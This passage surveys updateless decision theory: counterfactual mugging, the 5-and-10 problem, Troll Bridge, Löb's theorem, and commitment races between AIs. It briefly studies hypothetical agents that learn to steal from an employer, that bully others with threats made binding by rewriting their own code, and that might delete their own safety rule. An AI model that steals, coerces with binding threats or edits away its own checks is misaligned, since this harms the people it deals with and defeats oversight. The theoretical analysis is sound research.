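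An agent that minimized regret could do much worse. In a variant from the paper, option A pays ¼ + *p*/2, where *p* is the probability that the agent takes A, and option B always pays *p*/4 more than A. Always taking A earns ¾ and always taking B earns ¼, but regret is *p*²/4, which is lowest for the agent that always takes B.

The paper doesn't discuss the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, but the guarantee theorem applies there too. The agent can see what the boxes hold, so a hypothesis can recommend taking both and promise exactly that amount, and the promise is always met. The agent's average reward must therefore match the average contents of the boxes. Each time the agent leaves the $1,000 behind, it falls short by that amount, so it can do this only in a vanishing share of rounds. A perfect predictor who puts in the million only if the agent would leave the $1,000 will almost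 never put it in, so the agent averages about $1,000 a round, whereas UDT would get the million each time.

The same derivation applies to Agent Simulates Predictor. If a hypothesis can run the predictor's calculation, it can forecast the exact contents of the closed box, and the agent again learns to take both boxes. Giving the hypotheses more computing time can therefore cost the agent nearly a million dollars a round, if the predictor learns to expect this choice.

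Demski's *Two Types of Updatelessness* (2018) calls a problem "all-upside" if the agent that follows the better policy also receives the money, as in Agent Simulates Predictor. Counterfactual mugging is "mixed-upside", because the gain goes to a possible self that the paying agent no longer believes in. Demski thought a decision theory could get all-upside problems right without getting mixed-upside ones right. An inductive agent gets even all-upside problems wrong when one of its hypotheses can be used to compute the predictor's forecast, because the agent judges each choice by that round's reward.

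### Repeated counterfactual mugging

Counterfactual mugging doesn't appear in the paper either. Suppose Omega tosses a fresh coin every week. The agent has a choice only when the coin lands tails, so only those weeks count as decisions. If rewards are scaled so that paying the $100 gives 0 and refusing gives 0.01, the hypothesis "refuse, promise 0.01" is always accurate, and by the guarantee theorem the agent refuses in almost every such week. Omega foresees this and almost never pays on heads. An agent that always paid would average $4,950 a week, while the inductive agent averages about $0.

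Adding the heads weeks to the auction doesn't solve this. Each heads week would be a round with one option, accepting whatever Omega gives. A hypothesis that recommends paying on tails would need the $10,000 to make up for its losses, but that money goes to the highest bidder in the heads round. Another hypothesis can bid nearly $10,000 and collect it without ever recommending that the agent pay.

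To learn to pay, the agent would have to compare policies over longer periods. Over 100 weeks, always paying earns $495,000 on average, and always refusing earns nothing. Oesterheld and colleagues mention, without developing the idea, that a combinatorial auction, where bidders can bid for bundles, might optimize across decisions. With fresh coins, the agent does experience the benefits of paying, provided Omega responds to the policy the agent is trying out.

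### Learning to be updateless

An agent can't learn from experience that paying is worthwhile if Omega keeps using a single coin flip that landed tails. In *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024), Demski imagines that Omega returns every week after such a flip to ask for another $100. Had the coin landed heads, Omega would have paid $10,000 for each week in which the agent would have paid after tails. UDT pays forever, because the calculation under the prior is the same each week. An agent that learns from its rewards sees only the losses, which reach $10,000 after 100 weeks. Demski suspects that many people who would pay once would come to feel foolish for continuing to pay, especially if Omega uses a digit of pi instead of a coin.

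He thinks UDT has a more general problem with learning. A realistic agent has to discover what problem it is in, so it needs a broad prior, and a broad prior contains strange worlds. In his example, which works like No-mega, the prior gives a 50% chance to a world of lizards who reward agents for behaving updatefully in every other world. If the reward is large enough, an agent using UDT refuses to pay Omega even after it learns it is on Earth. So when we say that UDT pays in counterfactual mugging, we assume a prior without such worlds.

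Demski suggests, but does not fully endorse, a remedy called "Eventual Learning". At time *t*, the agent follows UDT using the beliefs it would have had at an earlier time *f(t)* as its prior, where *f(t)* grows without limit. Suppose these beliefs are always 100 weeks old. If Omega tosses a fresh coin each week, the agent has had time to learn that Omega is honest but has not yet updated on the latest toss, so it pays. If Omega instead reuses the result of a single toss, the agent pays for about 100 weeks and then stops. Similarly, the lizards stop influencing its decisions 100 weeks after it learns that it is on Earth.

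The definition allows *f(t)* = *t*, which would make the agent fully updateful, so whether the agent is updateless at all depends on the delay. Demski wants a delay that guarantees the agent will learn to pay when the coins are independent. But Omega can easily defeat a fixed delay by announcing the result of each toss and waiting 101 weeks before asking for the money, at which point the agent refuses.

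An imaginary critic in the post objects that an agent that expects to update has a reason to rewrite itself first, and that UDT gives up money in one branch only when it has a good reason, which Eventual Learning discards. Demski answers that a reason drawn from the prior is only as good as the prior. If an AI were unsure which of two priors humans hold, we would want it to find out, since acting forever on an even mixture could be disastrous by the standards of the correct prior. He also points out that nobody had yet proved UDT would avoid rewriting itself. Later sketches by Demski and colleagues rest on assumptions that don't obviously fit an agent with a broad, untrained prior.

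The alternative is to keep UDT and restrict the prior, so that the same actions are eventually best under the original prior and every updated version of it. This condition fails even for the single coin, where paying forever is best under the original prior and refusing forever is best under the updated one. Demski would therefore assume that a choice can have only a limited effect in branches the agent has ruled out. He compares this to the assumption in learning theory that the environment has no deadly traps, without which exploring may be irrational. He concedes that his assumption may not hold in reality. He suspects that a finite agent might meet the condition automatically, because it can believe in only finitely many connections between its choices and ruled-out branches at once, but he has no proof.

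He also sketches a compromise in which the two branches bargain. Suppose Omega will ask five times, the agent has $500, and the bargain maximizes the product of the final wealth in the two branches. The agent then pays twice and refuses after that, because paying twice gives $300 × $20,500, or 6.15 million, while paying three times gives 6.10 million. Demski calls this hand-wavy, since the agent in the paying branch gets nothing in return and has no reason to bargain unless the deal is part of a larger one.

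One commenter would have the agent keep its prior about physical facts but learn freely about mathematical ones. That agent would still pay in the coin case, but it would stop paying in the digit-of-pi case once it had learned the digit.

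## Irregular behaviour in finite updateless agents

An agent that pays Omega when the bet depends on a coin toss, but not when it depends on a digit the agent has already calculated, at least follows a rule that we could state in advance. Other approximations of UDT make choices that are wrong by the standards of both ideal UDT and common sense, such as taking $5 when they could take $10. More computing power does not reliably prevent these mistakes and sometimes causes them.

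### Taking $5 instead of $10

In the 5-and-10 problem, an agent chooses between a $5 bill and a $10 bill and cares only about money. LessWrong's *5 and 10* informally describes how the agent could mistakenly take the $5. The agent knows that it always takes the larger sum, so it reasons that if it took the $5, then $5 would have to be the larger sum, and it therefore takes the $5. An agent that searches for proofs about its own program can reach the same decision by valid steps.

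In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) describe an agent that chooses between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. It can read its own program and the world's program, which pays the value of the bill the agent takes. The agent spends a fixed time looking for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the $5 I get *x*, and if I take the $10 I get *y*", where *x* and *y* can be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof with *x* greater than *y*, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. If the search is long enough, the agent always finds such a proof and takes the $5, contrary to what we would expect.

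The reason is Löb's theorem, a result about theories such as PA. It would be natural to think that PA can show, for any statement *P*, that if PA proves *P* then *P* is true. Löb's theorem shows that PA can do this only for statements it can prove anyway. In symbols, with □*P* for "*P* is provable",

$$\Box(\Box P\to P)\to\Box P$$

To show that *P* is provable, it is enough to prove that if *P* is provable, then *P* is true. Let *P* be the statement "if the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets $0".

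1. Suppose *P* is provable. If the agent searches for long enough, it finds the proof.
2. According to *P*, the $5 bill pays more, so the agent takes it.
3. The first half of *P* is then true, because the world pays $5. The second half is true as well, because the agent doesn't take the $10, and in logic a false condition implies anything.
4. So if *P* is provable, *P* is true. PA can follow this argument, because it depends only on the two programs. By Löb's theorem, *P* is provable.

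The agent finds the proof and takes the $5. Demski and Garrabrant call the proof spurious, although it contains no error. Thinking for longer doesn't correct the agent, because the long search leads it to the proof. Limits on memory and speed don't prevent this either. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) proved a version of Löb's theorem for programs with such limits.

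The same circular argument can also be useful. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes two programs that read each other's code before playing the Prisoner's Dilemma once. Each cooperates if it finds a proof that the other will. If "both cooperate" were provable, both would find the proof and cooperate. By Löb's theorem, it is therefore provable, so they do cooperate. This still works with limited proof searches if the limit is high enough. A designer who found a way to keep agents from using Löb's theorem would also prevent this cooperation.

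The agent above takes the $10 only by default. It could instead search for proofs of what each bill pays, shortest first, and take the better bill. In this simple world it would take the $10, because the true payoffs have very short proofs. But spurious proofs can be short too, and they don't get much longer when the world becomes harder to predict. If the world paid the same amounts through a complicated program, the agent would find a spurious proof first. Checking proofs more carefully doesn't help. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, which credits Benja Fallenstein with discovering the problem, describes an agent that makes the wrong choice after checking a proof from a malicious source and finding it valid.

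*UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) traces the mistake to the agent knowing the order in which it searches. The agent in this model can tell whether any given statement is provable, which no finite agent can do. For each bill, it goes down a list of possible payoffs and records the first one it can prove. It can prove a false payoff only if it can prove that it won't take that bill. In that case it can prove every payoff for the bill, so it records whichever is first on the list. If the list for the $5 begins with 5 and the list for the $10 begins with 0, the agent takes the $5.

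Benson-Tilsen proves that the agent is certain to choose well in every world of this kind only if each list begins with the highest possible payoff. A proof that the agent won't take a bill would then make that bill look as good as possible. The agent would take the bill it had proved it wouldn't take, which can't happen if PA proves only true statements. Nesov had already proposed a more direct rule, known as playing chicken with the universe. The agent first looks for a proof that it won't take some action, and if it finds one, it takes that action immediately. Benson-Tilsen is not fully satisfied with this rule, because the agent sabotages its knowledge of itself and might delete the rule if it could edit its own program.

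### What exploration fixes

An agent that uses a logical inductor can make the same mistake without any spurious proof. Suppose one trader starts with most of the money and bets that the agent would get nothing if it took the $10. The agent believes the resulting price and takes the $5. The market then cancels the bet because the agent didn't take the $10, so the trader loses nothing and can make the same bet in the next problem. Running the inductor for longer doesn't help, because the market never gets data on what taking the $10 pays.

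Exploration solves this. If the agent takes a random bill in 2% of problems, it takes the $10 about once in every hundred problems, and the trader has to pay each time. The trader eventually runs out of money, the price becomes accurate, and the agent takes the $10 except when it explores. Uncertainty alone would not have this effect because, as Demski and Garrabrant point out, an agent that is 95% sure it faces the 5-and-10 problem can still make the usual mistake within that 95%.

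But exploration shows what happens when the agent takes an action unpredictably, and taking the same action as a policy may turn out differently. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent applying for a job as a security guard. The interviewer can read the agent's program and hires only guards who don't plan to steal. Suppose the job pays $200 a night and a theft adds $500. The interviewer can't foresee an exploratory theft, or may excuse it as a one-off, so the agent gets $700 on those nights. It learns that it earns more by stealing and adopts stealing as a policy. The interviewer sees this policy in the program and stops hiring the agent, which then gets nothing.

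### Troll Bridge

Troll Bridge is a decision problem that penalizes exploration. The idea is mainly Sam Eisenstat's, and Demski applies it to policy selection, in which an early stage chooses the program that a later stage runs. The agent gets 5 for staying where it is and 10 for crossing a bridge, but if it crosses because it is exploring, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets 0. The best policy is to cross whenever the agent isn't exploring.

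An agent that starts out believing the bridge is dangerous may never learn otherwise, because it crosses only when it explores, and the troll punishes it every time. This failure results from an unlucky prior. The more surprising claim is that an agent that starts out crossing safely will also stop crossing. Let *C* be the statement "if the agent crosses, it gets 0".

1. Suppose the early stage has a proof of *C* when it chooses a program.
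2. Suppose also that the agent crosses. Then either it is exploring or it chose a program that crosses.
3. It didn't choose such a program. Given the proof, the early stage values crossing at 0 and staying at 5, provided its prices have had time to adjust.
4. So the agent is exploring, the troll blows up the bridge, and the agent gets 0. This means that *C* is true.
5. The agent can follow this argument, so it can prove that *C* is true if it is provable. By Löb's theorem, *C* is provable.

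Once the early stage finds the proof, the agent crosses only when it explores, so it gets 5 instead of 10 in nearly every problem.

A shorter early stage only delays this. Suppose the early stage needs 40 steps to find the proof and prices that reflect it. If its length is the base-2 logarithm of the total number of steps, the agent can cross safely for about the first trillion problems. If the logarithm is applied twice, the agent can cross safely until the problem number has more than 300 billion digits. But the early stage must keep growing for its beliefs to keep improving, so it eventually finds the proof. In counterfactual mugging, by contrast, a slower-growing early stage lets the agent pay for more digits permanently, as long as they are hard enough to compute.

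Paul Christiano commented that he didn't believe the argument, though he hadn't thought about it too carefully. He warned that "sufficiently large" and the use of Löb's theorem needed great care. He suggested checking what happens if a trader with 90% of the initial money wants the agent to cross. If that trader could keep the price of crossing high despite the proof, step 3 would fail.

Demski answered that some inductors raise a statement's price to 100% immediately when someone proves it. In such a market, the trader would lose its money as soon as the theorem prover began to show that crossing was bad. Other inductors come to believe theorems quickly but not immediately. Demski would be surprised if they behaved very differently, but he could see how the delay might block the proof, and he hadn't checked the argument in detail. In a later post, *Troll Bridge*, he claims without giving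 a proof that an exploring agent that acts directly on an inductor's final prices may also cross safely for a long time and then stop. Demski's reply therefore answers Christiano's objection for one kind of inductor, but the result is only plausible for the others.

*Troll Bridge* also gives a fuller argument for agents whose probabilities obey logic exactly. With payoffs of 10 for crossing safely and 0 for staying, these agents refuse to cross even if the payoff for an explosion is only a millionth below 0, because the proof makes them certain that crossing would cause one. By contrast, an agent that weighed the risk, with payoffs of 5 for staying, 10 for crossing safely and 0 for an explosion, would cross unless it thought an explosion more likely than not.

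One commenter thinks refusing to cross is sane if the agent acts only on proofs. Such an agent would cross only if it had proved that crossing was safe, which in the version the commenter discusses means proving that its own theory is consistent. Only an inconsistent theory can prove its own consistency, and inconsistency is what makes the troll blow up the bridge. Demski finds the refusal reasonable for an agent that needs proof before it acts, but not for one that can take a calculated risk. He compares the second agent to a chess player who rejects a move because only a bad player would make it, but who believes this only because they have rejected the move.

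*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* presents the puzzle without a troll and attributes it to how the agent evaluates actions. The agent imagines taking an action, infers what must have caused it, and then works out the payoff from that cause. This reasoning is logically valid but a poor way to work out what an action would bring about. The post also considers an agent that searches only for proofs up to length *n*. The length of the bad proof grows in proportion to the logarithm of *n*, so squaring the limit only roughly doubles it, and a longer search gives the agent more than enough extra room to find the proof.

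The agent can't stop exploring, because it would go back to taking the $5. The chicken rule has the same drawback as exploration, since a troll can punish agents that cross because of it. A trial-and-error learner that doesn't reason about its own program can keep crossing if it starts out expecting the crossing to go well, because it never finds the proof that crossing is bad. An agent that does reason about its own program does worse on Troll Bridge when it has more computation.

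In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski suggests letting agents hold their own opinions about what would follow from actions they don't take, within a few coherence rules. An agent could then prove that crossing leads to disaster and still expect it to go well, so step 3 would fail. But in his earlier post on policy selection, he had complained that theories of this kind leave enough freedom to claim almost anything. The new proposal avoids this problem only if its coherence rules exclude bad opinions.

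### Paying for some digits but not others

In the digit version of counterfactual mugging, an agent that defers to its early beliefs pays only if those beliefs are uncertain about the digit. Its decision about a particular digit therefore depends on how much its early self can calculate.

Under UDT1.01's rule, an agent's thinking time grows in proportion to the length of the question. Such an agent pays when Omega uses the trillionth digit of pi, because its early self has no time to compute that digit. It refuses when Omega uses the third digit, the 4 in 3.14, because its early self already knows it. It also refuses if Omega replaces pi with a sequence that has a 0 in every even position and a 1 in every odd one, because it can see at a glance that a position such as 206,892,346 is even and so holds a 0.

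The notation Omega uses can change the agent's answer, even when the digit and the stakes stay the same. Suppose the early self gets a million steps for each character of the question, and Omega asks about the billionth digit of pi. Written as "1,000,000,000", the number has ten digits, so the early self gets about 10 million steps, too few to compute the digit. But if Omega writes the number as a billion strokes, the early self gets a million billion steps, which is more than enough to compute the digit, so the agent refuses.

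An ideal agent that is logically omniscient always refuses to pay, and one with a permanent logical prior that treats every digit as an even bet always pays. The finite agent sometimes pays and sometimes refuses, and Omega can decide which it does by choosing the notation.

There is a reasonable case for drawing a line somewhere, since an agent that paid for the third digit would have to act as if it didn't know something it could hardly avoid knowing. But it would be odd to pay only for digits one hasn't yet learned. An agent that knows pi as 3.14159 would pay for the seventh digit, which is 2, but would refuse after learning that digit. Before learning it, the agent would have wanted to commit to paying, so by its earlier standards it does worse as it learns more.

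Fixing the early beliefs permanently would prevent this, because later learning could not change them. But if the agent's thinking time grows with the length of the question, its behaviour still depends on the wording. A designer could have the agent first translate every number into ordinary notation, which would remove the padding from numbers written as strokes, but there are many other ways to pad a question, and recognizing them all would take computation.

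More computation shifts the boundary between the cases where the agent refuses to pay and those where it pays, but doesn't remove it. If the early self gets a thousand times as many steps per character, it can compute more digits, so the agent refuses in more cases, but it still pays when the digits are hard enough to compute. Lengthening the early stage in policy selection has the same effect.

### Acting on beliefs that are close to noise

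If the early stage is short enough to leave all the difficult digits unknown, the agent may not know much else at that stage either. Demski and Garrabrant describe a card game that shows how much can depend on an early estimate, and they regard it as equivalent to counterfactual mugging. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and can show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability *p* that the card is high, and Alice loses *p*² dollars.

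Suppose Bob can work out Alice's policy. If she shows only low cards, a hidden card must be high, so Bob says 1 and she loses $1. This happens half the time, so her average loss is 50 cents. If she never shows her card, Bob always says ½ and she loses 25 cents. She should therefore keep a low card hidden, although showing it would cost her nothing.

Suppose Bob may be naive, and say ½ whenever he can't see the card. Against a naive Bob, showing only low cards costs Alice an average of 12.5 cents. If *s* is the probability that Bob is shrewd, showing only low cards costs 12.5 + 37.5*s* cents on average, while hiding every card costs 25 cents. Alice should therefore show low cards only if *s* is below one third. If the agent estimates *s* at 20% at an early stage, after a few steps of calculation, it chooses to show them. If Bob is in fact shrewd, its average loss is twice what it would have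 been if it had hidden every card.

Policy selection can often avoid this mistake. The early stage could choose a program that looks up the later price of "Bob is shrewd" and hides low cards if that price is above one third. Bob's character doesn't depend on the agent's choice, so the agent loses nothing by learning about it. But the early stage has to recognize that this program is better than one that always shows low cards, and its estimates of the two programs' value may also be noisy.

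The agent may also face a situation its earlier self never thought of. Demski and Garrabrant argue that UDT makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee every possible situation, but an agent smaller than its world has to be able to think of new possibilities.

These errors differ from those of the small automata described earlier, which stick to first impressions because they have too little memory to track the evidence. An updateless agent may have all the later evidence and still follow a bad early choice because its policy requires it. Extra computation helps only if the early stage gets some of it before choosing, but then the early stage may learn too much, as Dai worried.

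Demski thinks an AI that updates too little could give up control to beings that we don't think exist, for example because its prior made their imaginary world likely, while an AI that updates too much could miss opportunities to cooperate with distant agents that reason as it does.

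## How long to think before committing

UDT 2, policy selection and UDT1.01 all need a way to decide how much an agent should know when it fixes its policy. Dai pointed out that an agent acts on noise if it commits too early, but if it waits too long, it will have learned facts it would have done better to ignore.

A small model puts numbers on this. Suppose Omega bets on a digit of pi with the usual stakes, so a policy of paying is worth $4,950 to an agent that doesn't know the digit. After *m* steps of thinking, the agent understands the offer well enough to accept it with probability 1 − 2⁻ᵐ. There is also a probability of *m*/20 that it has computed the digit by then, in which case it refuses to pay and gains nothing. If the two are independent, committing after *m* steps is worth

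$$4950\,(1-2^{-m})\Big(1-\frac{m}{20}\Big)$$

The agent does best to think for four steps before committing, which is worth about $3,710. Committing after one step is worth about $2,350, and after ten steps about $2,470. If the digit took ten times as long to compute, the agent should think for seven steps. The best stopping point therefore depends on how hard the digit is to compute, and estimating that itself takes some thought.

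### The cost of delay

Thinking also takes time, and the world keeps changing while an agent thinks. *Looking for Recommendations RE UDT vs. bounded computation / meta-reasoning / opportunity cost?*, a question on LessWrong, criticizes UDT for ignoring this. A real agent has to start acting before it has found the best policy, and the questioner wonders whether it should gradually approach what UDT would do or update on what it sees in the meantime.

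If the agent in the model above acts as soon as it commits, and each step of delay costs $400, it should stop thinking after two steps instead of four.

One answer is to separate choosing a policy from acting on it. The agent should decide as early as it sensibly can how it will use the conclusions of its later thinking, then keep thinking for as long as it practically can before it acts. The harm from delay then limits the total amount of thinking, while the danger of learning too much limits only the thinking the agent does before it chooses a policy.

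In Agent Simulates Predictor, an agent that has thought only briefly can resolve to take one box even if it later proves that the predictor expects it to take both. If it keeps to this policy, a forecast that it will take both boxes would be wrong, so the predictor is less likely to make that forecast. An agent that already has the proof treats the forecast as fixed and has no reason to adopt the policy.

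In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent can resolve to think longer, predict the other player's move and copy it. The other player then gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so it should cooperate. The agent must think long enough to discover this strategy but commit to it before working out the other player's move, because the strategy looks attractive only while either move still seems possible. The reply's author had not built such an agent and thought it far from clear how to make this trade-off.

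### Soto's case against a general rule

Soto argues in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* that no rule can make this trade-off correctly for every agent. The argument has six steps:

1. Reacting to facts is usually useful. Standard theorems on the value of information show that, in many circumstances, an agent expects to do better by learning before it chooses.
2. Reacting to a fact can also be costly. An agent that acts on the digit no longer follows a common plan with the self that would have found a different digit. If others can foresee its reaction, they can also use it to steer the agent.
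3. The same fact can help in one situation and hurt in another. A quiz host might ask whether the trillionth digit of pi is even, and Omega might bet on the same digit.
4. An agent that foresaw exactly these two situations could compute the digit for the quiz and then erase it from memory. But a finite agent doesn't know which situations it will face or which facts will matter in them.
5. It can't learn everything first and then decide what to use. If that decision depends on everything it has learned, the agent has already reacted to the facts. If the decision doesn't depend on them, the agent is simply being updateless.
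6. The agent therefore has to decide from its prior which facts to react to, and different priors give different answers.

The argument depends mostly on the fifth step. That step also applies to Ngo's suggestion of adding an earlier stage to decide how the next stage should choose a program, because the added stage also has either too little or too much information. In a separate set of informal notes, Soto calls it "impossible by definition" to have the full benefits of both learning and commitment.

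This means that no rule suits every prior, but, as Soto accepts, an agent with a reasonable prior might still do well. For instance, it might notice that discoveries in some areas are nearly always safe to act on. Demski's wish to start from human intuitions about what to ignore is also compatible with the argument, since the aim is a good prior rather than a universal rule.

Yudkowsky objected that updateless agents have no reason to fear information. They respond to each new fact as their past self would have wanted, so learning it can't hurt them unless someone punishes them for knowing it. Soto agreed and said he had exaggerated in calling such agents "scared". An updateless agent can learn freely, but it still has to decide in advance whether its actions should depend on what it learns, and it may decide wrongly.

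One commenter argues that an agent should update on calculations but not on observations, because it would then never have a reason to avoid thinking. The commenter doesn't expect bets on digits to be common. Soto replied that the boundary between the two kinds of information isn't sharp, and that other agents may not respect it. If those agents commit before doing certain calculations, an agent that updates on its own calculations will work out their commitments and give way.

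In his notes, Soto favours policy selection with an early stage that keeps learning slowly, so the agent might pay Omega for a long time and then stop. Soto believes that any problem this approach fails to solve is unsolvable. A reply to the notes describes the issue as one of order. The agent may know a fact from the start as long as it chooses how to respond to the fact without using it. Keeping that choice simple lets others predict it and cooperate. This explains why a powerful agent might imitate a weak one, but the agent still has to decide which facts to set aside.

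### Chicken

Soto expects counterfactual mugging itself to be very rare, but thinks the same trade-off arises wherever agents bargain or threaten each other. The standard example is Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. In this version, the first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's:

| | B swerves | B goes straight |
|---|---|---|
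| A swerves | 5, 5 | 2, 10 |
| A goes straight | 10, 2 | −10, −10 |

If both drivers can see the same coin, they can let it decide who goes straight, and each gets 6 on average.

Suppose A commits to going straight before B has decided anything, and B is updateful. B learns of the commitment, compares a payoff of 2 for swerving with −10 for crashing, and swerves, so A gets 10. B responded as well as it could to what it knew, but A committed because it could predict that response.

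A doesn't need to be sure that B is updateful. Let *u* be the probability that B is updateful, and suppose that if B isn't, it has also committed to going straight. Committing is worth 10*u* − 10(1 − *u*), or 20*u* − 10. If two drivers who wait flip a shared coin to decide who goes straight, waiting is worth 6*u* + 2(1 − *u*), or 2 + 4*u*. Committing is therefore better whenever *u* is above 75%.

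Suppose both drivers start with a *u* of 80%. Each expects 6 from committing and 5.2 from waiting, so both commit, and both get −10. Their arithmetic was correct, but each relied on a prior that was wrong about the opponent they met, and their commitments prevented them from correcting it.

In a large population whose members switch to whichever approach does better, the share who wait would settle at 75%. One meeting in sixteen would end in a crash, and everyone would average 5, compared with 6 if nobody committed. But members must learn from earlier meetings to reach even this balance, and an agent that fixed its policy at the outset may not do so.

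Having more computing power than the opponent doesn't solve the problem. In a discussion under Demski's 2019 post *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, one participant defends a version of UDT that searches for proofs about its opponent. Another asks how a human should play Chicken against such an agent if it could simulate the human completely. The human should go straight, because the agent will discover this and swerve. The first participant agrees that he could beat the agent this way himself.

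### Commitment races

Dai's worry that rival builders would give their AIs too little time to think has the same source. An AI that commits sooner can make the others take its commitment into account, and it avoids learning of theirs.

The payoffs from Chicken show how far this race could go. Suppose the AI with the shorter early stage always goes straight and the other swerves, while two AIs with equal early stages flip a shared coin to decide which one swerves. Each time a builder halves its AI's early stage, the AI chooses slightly worse policies and loses 1 point. If the two start equal and one builder halves the time once, that builder gets 9 and its rival gets 2. If the rival then halves its own time twice, the rival gets 8 and the first builder gets 1. Once both have halved their times four times, each averages 2, which either could have had by thinking for the full time and always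 swerving. One more halving would still raise a builder's payoff to 5, so the race could continue.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, describes the same pressure among agents in general. He considers agents that choose only by expected consequences and don't care whether someone's bad behaviour created their options. He calls such agents bullies, because they threaten others whenever they expect the victim to give in, and cowards, because they give in to credible threats unless they have a reputation to protect. Among them, whoever commits first can largely dictate what the others do.

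An agent commits "first" here if it commits before it learns of the other agent's commitment, regardless of clock time. It can learn of that commitment just by reasoning about the other agent. Kokotajlo compares becoming updateless to making many commitments at once. All the agents would benefit if everyone learned more before committing, but each one gains by committing a little earlier than the rest.

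In his example, two AIs, A and B, resolve to punish anyone who bullies them, but they define bullying slightly differently. One uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. Suppose they have $100 to divide, they get nothing if they fail to agree, and B has no use for more than $50. The Nash solution gives each of them $50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives A about $67 and B about $33, two thirds of the most each could gain. If each AI has adopted the standard that favours it, their demands add up to about $117, and each punishes the other as a bully.

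Kokotajlo argues that even an agent that will become intelligent may not foresee this problem in time, because the pressure to commit early acts on it before it is intelligent enough. Soto adds that intelligence helps less here than with most tasks. A more capable Go player finds it easier to beat a human, but no easier to beat a copy of itself. Similarly, agents that become better at cooperating may also become better at getting slightly more than their share.

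Another objection is that people rarely carry out devastating threats. Kokotajlo replies that an AI could make a threat binding by changing its own code, that others could verify this more easily, and that some AIs may be hard to retaliate against. He doesn't claim that disaster is likely, and he is not certain that the problem is big. He recalls resolving to be updateless when he first heard of the idea, and he is now glad that he had no way to bind himself.

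It is also unclear whether agents that commit early would survive for long. Soto compares them to gamblers who stake everything on each bet. A gambler who makes ten such bets, each with an 80% chance of winning, has an 11% chance of having any money left. Updateful agents avoid such losses, but bullies may take most of what they have, so the comparison doesn't show which kind would last longer.

### Separate veils of ignorance

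In *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, Demski argues that these difficulties come from UDT itself and not just from a poor approximation of it. UDT makes clear sense for a single player with no logical uncertainty. It also does well against updateful agents, because it can decide in advance to bully them or to ignore their bullying. But when two UDT agents interact, each must in effect choose without seeing the other's choice.

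Chicken has more than one equilibrium, meaning an outcome where neither player can gain by changing only its own move. A can go straight while B swerves, or the reverse. The players have to coordinate on one equilibrium, and in most accounts they do so by playing repeatedly, in reality or in imagination, and learning what to expect from each other. A UDT agent that fixes its policy before this learning can't tell which equilibrium it is in.

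Learning doesn't guarantee a good outcome either. If agents learn about each other by imagining many rounds of a game, they turn it into a repeated game. By the folk theorem, such games have very bad equilibria as well as good ones. Demski knows of ways to get agents into an equilibrium without learning, but they seem artificial to him.

Demski suggests that even cooperation by proof resembles learning. His example is two programs that each cooperate if they can prove that the other will. One way to work out what they do is in rounds, treating a statement as provable if it held in every earlier round. Before the first round there are no earlier rounds, so every statement counts as provable and both programs cooperate. Each then cooperates in every later round because the other always has. Against a program that always defects, the same rule gives cooperation in the first round and defection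 ever after. In repeated games, this strategy is called Grim Trigger. Demski offers the comparison as an intuition, not a proof.

A UDT agent, as he describes it, wants the option of moving first in every game and also wants to know how everyone else will react. Two such agents end up in "a race to make the most uninformed decision". Each needs to commit quickly so that the other takes its commitment into account, which leaves less time to choose a whole policy, a harder problem than choosing an action.

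The same problem affects moral theories that ask people to choose rules from behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing what position they will occupy. A single agent can coordinate its possible selves this way because they all share its prior, but separate agents might not share one. People usually agree on many things because they have long been learning about the same world, and an agent that steps behind a veil discards what it learned.

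Suppose two agents, A and B, each get 10 if they go to the same meeting place. A's prior gives a 90% chance that B will go to the station, and B's prior gives a 90% chance that A will go to the harbour. A therefore goes to the station and B goes to the harbour, each with an expected payoff of 9, and both get nothing. Either could adopt the policy of watching where the other goes and following, but if both do this, neither sets off.

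Demski still thinks agents should be updateless about the physical world, though he finds it uncomfortable to treat logical uncertainty so differently. He suggests that an agent could learn to be updateless, aiming for UDT's results without relying on a fixed prior. Two agents that had learned enough about the range of possible situations might then construct matching veils. He is unsure whether this would help them coordinate.

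### Making early commitment less profitable

A driver who always swerves for a committed opponent rewards the commitment. One suggestion under Soto's post is to go straight often enough that the opponent would have done better to share a coin. If B goes straight with probability *r* against a committed A, A expects 10(1 − *r*) − 10*r*, or 10 − 20*r*. When *r* is above 20%, this is less than the 6 A would expect from sharing a coin. With *r* at 21%, A averages 5.8, and B averages about −0.5 instead of the 2 it would get by always swerving.

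The policy works only if A predicts it before committing. If A has already committed, B's resistance only leaves both worse off. Soto also asks what stops A from making a further commitment to punish anyone whose idea of fairness differs from its own. Two agents that resist demands above their "fair share" still need to agree on what that share is, which the AIs dividing $100 failed to do.

Another proposal makes every commitment provisional for a fixed period. When the period ends, each agent either confirms its commitment, making it binding, or withdraws it, and can base this decision on what the others have already decided. Two drivers who both announced that they would go straight could then still avoid the crash. But the agents need to adopt the protocol before they meet, and they may start a new race to confirm first.

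*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an April 2025 post about artificial superintelligence, originally argued that an agent can resist pressure from another by making its own commitment before simulating the other. Within days, the post's author reported a potentially fatal flaw. The post still claims that if both sides race and their demands overlap slightly, its proposed solution can prevent a disaster. In the division of $100, the overlap is about $17, so preventing all-out war would save most of what the two could lose, though it would not stop them from racing.

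A commenter under Demski's post suggests that a powerful AI use its computation to look for flaws in decision theories before relying on any of them. A reply points out that thinking longer may make the AI too hard for others to predict, so it could miss a chance to cooperate.

### Leaving room for new possibilities

Open-minded updatelessness, which dates from 2023, lets an agent revise a commitment when it discovers a possibility it had never considered. The agent works out what prior it would have had if it had thought of this possibility at the start, then follows the best policy under that prior. Evidence about possibilities it *had* considered doesn't release it from the commitment. An agent that agreed to pay Omega still pays after seeing tails, because it knew from the start that the coin might land tails.

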